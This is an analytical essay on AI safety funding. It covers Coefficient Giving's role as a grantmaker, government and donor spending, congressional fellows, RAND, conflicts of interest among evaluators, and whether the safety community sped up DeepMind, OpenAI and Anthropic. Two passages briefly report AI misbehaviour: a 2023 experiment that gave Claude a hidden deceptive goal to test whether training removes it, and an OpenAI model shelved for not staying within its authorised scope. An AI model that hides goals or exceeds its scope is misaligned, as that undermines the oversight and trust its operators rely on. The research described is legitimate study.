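The best evidence that a donor sets part of the agenda comes from Coefficient Giving. In May 2026 one of its staff published a recruitment post on the EA Forum, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which says that proposals often get "some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator". The staff also increasingly decide what the field is missing, recruit a founder and help that person start an organisation. They closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this.

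The post's examples of missing projects include a credible scorecard of AI companies, better ways to monitor models' written reasoning, and more outside auditors. Many critics of the industry would like some of these too. Still, Coefficient Giving decides which gaps are critical, and a founder it recruits to fill one starts from the funder's opinion of what matters. This approach has a good defence, because waiting for applications is a poor way to get auditors if the field needs them and nobody is applying.

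Individual staff members at Coefficient Giving have a lot of influence over its grants. In the recruitment post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written after August 2026, the head of the organisation's AI safety grantmaking says that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. According to the post, a new grantmaker would be expected to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million.

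Some grantmakers came straight from university. A commenter pointed out that the people a Coefficient Giving manager gave as examples had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. Quick decisions make sense if very powerful AI is a few years away, but when fewer people check each grant, one person's blind spot can affect many more projects.

Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving needed so many more staff when five well-known groups could each use another $10 million. The manager answered that some groups hold back because they are looking for other donors, and that "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". So some grantees also see dependence on one donor as a problem.

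### How much money there is

The figures below come from Coefficient Giving and the LessWrong history, except those for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, which come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the EA Forum. They count different things, so adding them up would be misleading.

| Funder | Period | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Commitments to technical safety, security and building the field |
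| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same, as its staff expected in the autumn |
| FTX Future Fund | February to August 2022 | $18.7 million | Named AI safety grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $35 million | Grants, mostly on existential risk from AI |
| UK safety institute and its taskforce | 2023 to 2025 | $159 million | Mostly stated budgets |
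| ARIA, a British research agency | Several years | $74 million | The budget of one AI safety programme |
| Canada's safety institute | Five years | $36.5 million | A stated budget |
| AI Safety Fund, run by an industry body | 2024 and 2025 | $9.2 million | Two rounds of grants |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It hires people from the community for a month or two to recommend grants. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, so he funds a more restrictive agenda than some other donors would.

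Published totals for Coefficient Giving's grants vary a lot. In late 2025 Transformer put its grants for "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024, while Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million. Transformer probably counted only grants already published in one category, and Coefficient Giving publishes some grants late and others not at all. The bulletin's estimate for 2025 is $400 million, higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure, perhaps because Coefficient Giving doesn't mention policy grants in its figure.

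The bulletin's rows for 2025 add up to roughly $550 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters. The total for 2026 is expected to be about $1.8 billion, with Coefficient Giving's share falling to 56%. These are rough estimates because some rows overlap.

The drop may make the other money look more independent than it is. Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety funders, and two donors who follow the same advice are little more independent than a single donor. The OpenAI Foundation is another newcomer, with an expected $250 million. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends on the company, and many of the researchers it might fund would study OpenAI's products.

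Companies' spending on safety is hard to separate from their other spending. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can count the cost as safety or as product development. Companies' promises are also a poor guide to what they spend. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on the control of superintelligence, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

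Even so, a donor can spend far less than the industry and still dominate independent research. If AI companies spent $100 billion a year on developing AI, including $1 billion on safety (both figures are invented), the bulletin's expected $1.8 billion from donors would be less than 2% of the companies' total spending but more than they spent on safety.

| Compared with | Total | Coefficient Giving's share |
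|---|---|---|
| All spending on AI | $101.8 billion | 1% |
| All spending on AI safety | $2.8 billion | 36% |
| Donors' spending on AI safety | $1.8 billion | 56% |

Defenders who call the donors small are thinking of the first row, while critics who call them dominant are thinking of the last. The last row matters most to a researcher who wants to stay outside the companies, because a company's internal safety budget pays only its own staff and contractors.

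### Did governments overtake the donors?

The LessWrong history claims that government money "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023", which would greatly weaken the critics' case. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants and the founding of organisations, and sorts them into 18 research directions. It also counts preprints that matched keywords for each direction. The history warns that its event counts reflect what the author recorded rather than everything that happened.

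The claim looks plausible for 2023. Britain's taskforce had a budget of £100 million (about $125 million), while Open Philanthropy and SFF together gave about $88 million that year, according to the history.

Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025, more than the roughly $339 million of government money that the history lists for its whole period. Much of that government money is in budgets that will be spent over several years. Adding two years of the British institute's running costs, at about £50 million a year, brings the government total to only about $464 million.

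The history reached a different conclusion because it missed much of the philanthropic money. It records about $28 million from Open Philanthropy for technical safety in 2024, a sixth of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving now reports for a broader category. Its main list has only 79 entries, some of them annual totals, while the bulletin counts 226 grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone. Coefficient Giving published its figures later, so the history could not have included them, but they reverse its conclusion.

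Another finding is that grants and research attention rarely go to the same subjects. Interpretability received roughly $1 million in grants and has about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from the field's average number of papers per dollar. If that is right, researchers can take up a subject without waiting for donors.

But the grants clearly didn't pay for the papers. The history counts about 1,220 interpretability preprints from 2020 to 2025, so $1.04 million comes to about $850 per paper, barely a week's pay for a researcher. Companies, universities and general grants must have covered the rest. A grant to a training programme counts as field-building even if most of the programme's students go on to study interpretability.

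The labels can also make funding appear to come before research. The history dates funding for AI control from 2021, before the subject attracted much research. That money seems to consist largely of grants to Redwood, which, according to the same history, had a formal research plan for AI control only by 2023. Labeling those grants as AI control funding would make a donor who backed a promising group in 2021 appear to have predicted the group's next subject.

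A better test would track people instead of keywords. Researchers could record what each grant recipient worked on in the two years before and after the grant, and compare this with the work of applicants who narrowly missed out.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) described the findings in the *Fortune* article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

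The reporter, Brendan Bordelon, normally covers lobbying by technology companies, according to the forum post *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*. His critics in the safety community could say that he made an ordinary practice sound sinister. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government, and Congress has few technical experts of its own.

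The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed many of the fellows. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes it as a young organisation that trained people with technical expertise and helped them find one- or two-year posts. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start.

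Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was separate. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said Horizon's founders had run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they could set up their own organisation. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile account, reports that he also dismissed the idea that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. That may well be true, but a donor can still influence which fellows are selected by choosing the people who select them.

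Horizon states that it takes no money from governments or companies, according to fundsforNGOs, a website for charities seeking grants. This addresses one conflict of interest but doesn't show how much Horizon depends on wealthy individuals. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30 million in gifts to Horizon, based on tax filings, including $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. More than half the total came through organisations like the National Philanthropic Trust, which mostly pass on other people's money, so the filings don't show who originally gave it.

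Horizon also has strong supporters. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommends the organisation to donors and says that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. A supporter would take this as evidence that the programme works, while a critic would see donor influence that lasts long after the grant ends.

Neither fact shows that the fellows changed a law. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, feared they would help bring in licences that only a few large companies could get. Congress never passed a law requiring such licences. To measure the fellows' influence, researchers could compare the bills an office introduced before and after a fellow arrived. They could then compare those bills with the ones from offices that asked for a fellow but didn't get one. A comparison with all other offices would be misleading, because a senator who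 wants an AI fellow probably cares about AI already.

### RAND and a speech from 2017

In its other main story, in December 2023, *Politico* reported that the RAND Corporation had helped to draft Biden's executive order, particularly the part that required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the charge in a letter to RAND's head, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI. That is a small part of RAND's income, but it could easily be most of what RAND spends on that subject.

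Cruz's best evidence was that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to Congress a few weeks earlier. This suggests influence, but the order covered much besides powerful models, so other groups could probably find their recommendations in it too. Comparing RAND's success rate with theirs would be more informative.

RAND acknowledges that it helped. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reported that RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said its job is to research important subjects and share the results. RAND later told Fox News that its researchers had provided expertise because policymakers asked for it, and that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order. Cruz sensibly demanded documents, since emails and drafts could show who asked for RAND's help and who wrote which sentences.

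He is less careful in the rest of his letter. He calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although Moskovitz and Tuna, not the companies, fund it. He also says Matheny sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but Matheny had left it in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

A House committee complained about the quality of such research. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* describes its letter to the agency that housed the new US AI Safety Institute. The committee worried that the institute would pay outside groups whose AI research nobody had properly reviewed or could reproduce. The letter didn't name RAND but referred to one of its reports.

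In 2017, while he ran IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, Matheny gave a talk to effective altruists that his critics now quote. He told his young audience how much good they still had time to do (Matheny, 2017). Fox News quoted a less innocent-sounding passage, in which he said government jobs offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" for effective altruists. He also recommended working for contractors and think tanks that advise the government.

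Matheny clearly hoped that people who shared his values would gain influence. The anonymous former defence official called this an effort to "infiltrate", which suggests a secrecy that hardly fits a transcript on effective altruism's main website. The same official claimed that Matheny had since carried out every part of his plan. Supporting that claim would require evidence about his hiring, for example that he passed over better-qualified people because they didn't fear AI.

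The best-documented of Matheny's hires is Ben Buchanan. In 2019 Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. When he moved to the White House, he hired Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan then helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged Trump to keep. The Washington Examiner obtained records of the arrangement for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which also notes that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

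The records partly help Buchanan, though. Georgetown kept paying his salary while he worked in the White House, but the government reimbursed the university every month. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, an obvious qualification for the job. Many people who worry about China and have no interest in effective altruism wanted the same limits on chips.

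### Industry lobbying and other donors

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro. That total covered every subject the companies cared about, including tax and competition law. Open Philanthropy's $16 million for RAND and Good Ventures' $11.8 million for Horizon equal 40% of it, and went mostly to AI and a few related technologies. Defenders of the fellows can point out that the lobbying money would pay for hundreds of them, but it is not obvious that the donors spent less than the companies on AI policy.

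The comparison is rough, because RAND's grant paid for research as well as advice, and companies also influence politicians through trade groups and campaign donations. Companies can also write their own proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a complete plan for federal AI rules that OpenAI published in June 2026. The plan would turn several states' laws into a federal one and then stop states from making their own. OpenAI released it the day after a White House order on AI, the same week Altman met congressional leaders.

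Donors outside effective altruism have also paid for government staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid people in the White House science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. If it is wrong for donors with a stake in AI to pay officials' salaries, it is wrong for Schmidt as well as for Moskovitz.

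AI ethics groups also depend on foundations, but receive much less from them. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new research organisation. That is about four-fifths of the total that ten American philanthropies promised in 2023 for work on present harms. Redwood will receive more than $35 million a year from its latest grant, over 60 times the annual amount of DAIR's 2023 grant from the Ford Foundation.

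The Ford Foundation can influence AI ethics in the same way. It might be as reluctant to fund a researcher who thinks facial recognition does more good than harm as Coefficient Giving would be to fund one who doubts that AI is dangerous. Ford's grants are smaller, but a small grant can matter more to a group with few other donors.

### Funders, evaluators and laboratories

METR tests how dangerous advanced models are, so the public has to trust its independence. Transformer, itself a Coefficient Giving grantee, reported that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. METR has also hired people who used to work for Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, once worked at OpenAI and became head of safety at the government's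 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His wife was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

It is less clear whether METR depends directly on Coefficient Giving. A commenter on the recruitment post wrote that Coefficient Giving had funded "almost all" of a list of five groups that included METR, but METR may have been an exception. Coefficient Giving has, however, announced more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR.

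People in other professions also marry colleagues and move between employers, and Transformer's sources generally thought that people in AI safety handled these ties in good faith. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules exist even for people acting in good faith, because outsiders can't see anyone's motives and honest people can misjudge their own.

| Tie | What ordinary rules would ask for |
|---|---|
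| An official's spouse works for a funder | The official stays out of decisions in which the funder is a party, unless an ethics officer allows it |
| An evaluator used to work for the company under test | A gap of at least a year before testing that company's models |
| An evaluator still owns shares in an AI company | Selling them, or not testing that company or its rivals |
| A funder has a financial interest in an AI company | Naming the funder and the interest in every report on the company or its rivals |

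The table should include rivals because a harsh report on OpenAI might help Anthropic. Someone with Anthropic shares therefore has a reason to be too hard on OpenAI as well as too easy on Anthropic.

Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic shows how hard it can be to remove a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner reports that in 2025 he transferred the stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer gains personally if Anthropic does well, which is an improvement, but the charity gains because it will have more to give away. People who run it may believe that more money for their causes will save lives, and that belief could influence them as much as a personal profit would.

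The federal rule in the table's first row would also fail to cover the most likely problem at CAISI. Coefficient Giving itself will seldom be a party to a decision there, but a group that depends on its money might apply for a contract to test models. Christiano could help decide whether to award that contract without breaking the rule as it is usually written. CAISI could prevent this by treating any group that gets, for example, more than a quarter of its income from a spouse's employer as if it were that employer. Evaluators would then have to publish what share of their income each large donor provides.

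## Whether the safety community helped start the race to AGI

People who warned that AGI could be a catastrophe have helped to fund, staff and publicise DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that led the race to build it. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in its first funding round. Gebru accused effective altruists in 2022 of fueling the race, and some safety advocates have come to agree with her.

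The charge could mean that these companies wouldn't exist without the community's support, or only that they would have moved more slowly. There are good records of who gave what, but much less evidence of what would have happened without that support.

### DeepMind's first investor

In 2010 Demis Hassabis wanted Peter Thiel to invest in DeepMind. According to *DeepMind and Google*, he spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Thiel funded, and gave a talk there mainly to get a minute with Thiel. According to LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, Yudkowsky hosted the conference.

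Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same value. Thiel met DeepMind's founders the next day. He later put in about $2.25 million, the company's first significant investment, according to Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says that Yudkowsky played a role in the introduction. Jaan Tallinn's fund invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

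The community therefore made the introduction, but most of the early money came from Thiel, who had his own reasons for investing. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, says Thiel liked the company partly because it was unfashionable, and stopped investing by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and mainstream. DeepMind ran short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014. Another rich contrarian might have invested in 2010, but the founder who spent a year pursuing Thiel probably didn't have many other offers.

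### The grant to OpenAI

Elon Musk and Sam Altman have given different accounts of why they founded OpenAI in 2015. *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* reports Musk's version, in which Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk wanted the opposite of Google, and he took that to be an open-source nonprofit.

In a February 2023 post, reprinted by Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had probably "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky had recently been blaming people like Altman for the human extinction he expected, so the post may have been partly a taunt.

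In a remark quoted on the site Quotewise, Yudkowsky says that a conference about preventing an AI disaster led to OpenAI, which he calls "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He thinks its founders worried about a secret elite getting hold of AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it properly, and giving everyone access does nothing to solve that.

Effective altruist money reached OpenAI in March 2017. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced $10 million a year for three years and a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky. He would oversee safety and governance with one other director, visit about once a week, and encourage work on alignment and policy. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from this partnership than from the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more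 influence than groups that only worked on reducing risk.

The grant was large for the time. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* puts Musk's donations at $38 million, and Open Philanthropy promised almost four-fifths of that amount.

It also involved conflicts of interest, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy said it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable partners based largely on its technical advisers' views. Open Philanthropy was right to disclose the ties, but doing so didn't make the advice more independent.

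Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected to the grant within weeks. By his count, it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if OpenAI didn't much need the money, it must be gaining Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety project. An endorsement can attract recruits who would have ignored an ordinary technology company.

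It is hard to tell what the board seat achieved. OpenAI still listed Karnofsky as a director in early 2018. One forum user remembers Ajeya Cotra saying that the seat had led to positive changes, which she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. This may be true, but without details outsiders can't weigh the benefits against the harm. The board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 suggests that a seat on it carried less power than it seemed to.

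### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues in December 2020, after disputes over its leadership and AI safety, and founded Anthropic the next month, according to Business Today's *Anthropic eyes historic listing*. The company raised $124 million in its first funding round. Anthropic said that Tallinn led the round and that Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt were among the other investors.

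Sam Bankman-Fried, a notorious donor to the movement, led Anthropic's next round, of $580 million. Tallinn says that FTX invested $500 million, or 71% of the $704 million raised in the two rounds, in shares without voting rights.

Anthropic's personal ties to effective altruism are even closer. Karnofsky now works there. Moskovitz thanks Daniela Amodei for "luring him to San Francisco" for the meeting that began their fourteen years of giving together. Co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that he and Dario Amodei shared a car as doctoral students and discussed which charities could do the most good.

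Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* adds several more:

- Ben Mann, whom it calls a co-founder, published a post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".
- Dario Amodei, the co-founder Jack Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Askell used to be married to William MacAskill.
- Nearly 30 employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

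More than 60 current and former employees have signed the same pledge, according to a *Financial Times* count cited in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* ("Why Anthropic's IPO leads to a charity boom"). People also continue to move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined the funder full-time in 2019, left to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

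If investors and recruits chose Anthropic because of the safety community's ideas, the community helped build the company. Whether the Amodeis are effective altruists themselves, which they deny, matters little to that question.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Moskovitz puts the chance that OpenAI would not have started without Open Philanthropy at "effectively 0%". He must be right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant. He thinks that without the grant OpenAI would have sought its next investment and created its for-profit company sooner than 2019. Other early donors might also have given more. He hopes that the grant slowed AI down.

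Altman testified that becoming a for-profit was the only way for OpenAI to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). His testimony supports the idea that $30 million could not have taken the company very far, but it was also his defence against Musk's lawsuit, so he had a reason to say so.

A forum user told Moskovitz that the money might still have mattered, because frontier research is a gamble. Suppose each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a spectacular result. Another $30 million would then raise the chance of at least one success from 63% to 73% for a laboratory that can already afford 100 attempts, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% for one that can afford 500.

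Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had seen investors pay for an exciting story and small signs of progress. He also pointed out that OpenAI's original backers had offered up to $1 billion, which it could in theory have drawn on.

People from the safety community probably sped up AGI development more than its money did. In *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, an EA Forum discussion, a commenter guesses that staff with effective altruist or longtermist motives at OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though few others the commenter has talked to put the speed-up so high. The commenter thinks Open Philanthropy's money made little difference, and that most of these staff would have worked at OpenAI without the grant.

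The history of OpenAI's language models makes it plausible that the safety community helped start the race to AGI. Dario Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, he argued that the company should enlarge its models as fast as possible but delay their release to allow time to make them safe. In April 2019 OpenAI showed Bill Gates an improved GPT-2, which eased his doubts about Microsoft's investment. Microsoft then supplied a computer with ten thousand specialised chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3.

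In January 2020 he and several future Anthropic colleagues published the "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Some safety advocates think publishing them was reckless, because it showed competitors how to catch up. Hao reports that GPT-3 drew interest at Google, DeepMind and Meta, though most of their executives held back until ChatGPT appeared.

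None of this proves that the race would have started much later without people from the safety community. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design that GPT models use. Alec Radford built the first GPT, and Ilya Sutskever, who was officially in charge of scaling up the models, had come from Google. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a deposition in which Musk calls Sutskever "the most crucial recruit". Neither man owed his interest in neural networks to LessWrong. But a delay of even a year or two would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks safety research is short of time.

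Tallinn says that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he hadn't, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. But Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table* reports that venture firms passed on the company for years because they disliked its unusual structure and thought it cared too much about safety to make money. Anthropic didn't want to depend on venture firms either, and told investors that it meant to keep those firms' stakes small. None owns more than 2%.

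The Amodeis could probably have raised the money for an ordinary AI company. The community's support let them start one that venture firms disliked and gave it a reputation for caution that may have attracted staff. Tallinn admits that sympathetic investors may have helped with early recruitment.

### The careful developer

Anthropic's main defence is that someone will build very powerful AI, and that careful people should be among the leaders rather than leave the work to careless ones. Careful developers can study the most capable models, show that safety measures are affordable and press rivals to copy them. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

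Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* gives an example of the research from 2023. Evan Hubinger wanted to give a version of Claude a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and see whether standard training would remove the deception. Kaplan warned him that it might, because deceiving people could be inefficient. Researchers can't settle such a question about capable models without one to test. But Amodei's own proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees suggests that researchers could do some of this work without starting a rival company.

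Another argument is that if everyone worried about catastrophe refused to work on advanced AI, the people still building it would be less worried on average. One forum user thinks a small delay would be far from worth that.

Whether Anthropic's safety work makes up for speeding up AGI depends on how much sooner AGI arrives as a result. Suppose that each extra year of preparation would cut the remaining risk of catastrophe by a tenth. A company that brings AGI forward by six months must then reduce the risk by about 5% in other ways to offset the lost time. If it brings AGI forward by three years, it must reduce the risk by about 27%. One good safety team might manage the smaller reduction, but the larger one would require Anthropic to change how the whole industry behaves.

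The obvious objection is that every new company can call itself the careful one. Musk wanted OpenAI to be a safer alternative to Google, and some of its staff later left to start Anthropic as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Each new company gave the others another rival. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, a column from November 2026, complains that Anthropic can always justify its speed by pointing to less cautious competitors, especially in China.

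The defence would be more convincing if Anthropic had to stop at some point fixed in advance. Some forum users had hoped that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, would make it do so. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. That position is understandable for a company in a race, but a careless company could adopt the same rule.

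Investors may also have misunderstood what they were funding when they backed Anthropic, which was one of the leading AI companies by 2026. When he announced the first funding round, Amodei said he expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". According to one forum user, Moskovitz sincerely believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier, while several employees said that it had never explicitly promised this.

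### What the pauses of 2026 show

Anthropic's defenders can point to its postponement of a training run in November by at least six weeks, and to Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down. A company that had stayed away from the frontier would have had no training run to postpone and would have found it harder to win Altman's support.

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This counts against the claim that the world needed Anthropic, because the company that Anthropic's founders had left over safety was also willing to stop some of its work. Defenders could answer that OpenAI acted partly because Anthropic had made caution respectable, though OpenAI's own accidents are a simpler explanation.

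Six weeks is also less than a quarter of six months, the low end of the forum commenter's estimate. The two periods aren't strictly comparable, because the estimate covers the whole field and the postponement affected only one company's next model. A long pause while its rivals kept going would be a better test of the careful developer.

### Investors with doubts

Wei Dai, a well-known LessWrong writer, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

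Tallinn had similar doubts, and discussed them with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares around the time he invested. He has described his approach as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and he accepts that its critics have a fair point. Still, he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

Karnofsky has defended the grant to OpenAI in similar terms. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare, but that OpenAI had also set good precedents. He called the claim that it was a negative force "highly debatable".

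### Records that could settle it

In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to review the OpenAI grant informally every year and ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did. Publishing those reviews would be the easiest way to test the claim that the board seat was worth having. OpenAI's accounts and correspondence with investors from 2017 to 2019 would show how soon it would have run out of money and whether anyone else was ready to fund it.

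The most useful documents about Anthropic and DeepMind would be the offers they turned down and the rejections they received. If Anthropic refused venture money on good terms in 2021, Tallinn is right that it didn't need him, but if every firm rejected it, his investment and Bankman-Fried's mattered much more.

Hiring records could test the argument about people. Researchers could ask the early employees of each company what other jobs they had been offered and whether the company's attitude to safety had persuaded them to join. The other offers matter because an engineer who would otherwise have trained language models at Google made less difference to the race than one who would have stayed in physics. Researchers should also ask the people who turned the companies down.

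Google's internal plans from before ChatGPT would be the best evidence of how much Amodei's team sped up the race. If Google's executives had already scheduled a model as large as GPT-3, the team probably brought the race forward by months, but if not, it may have done so by years.
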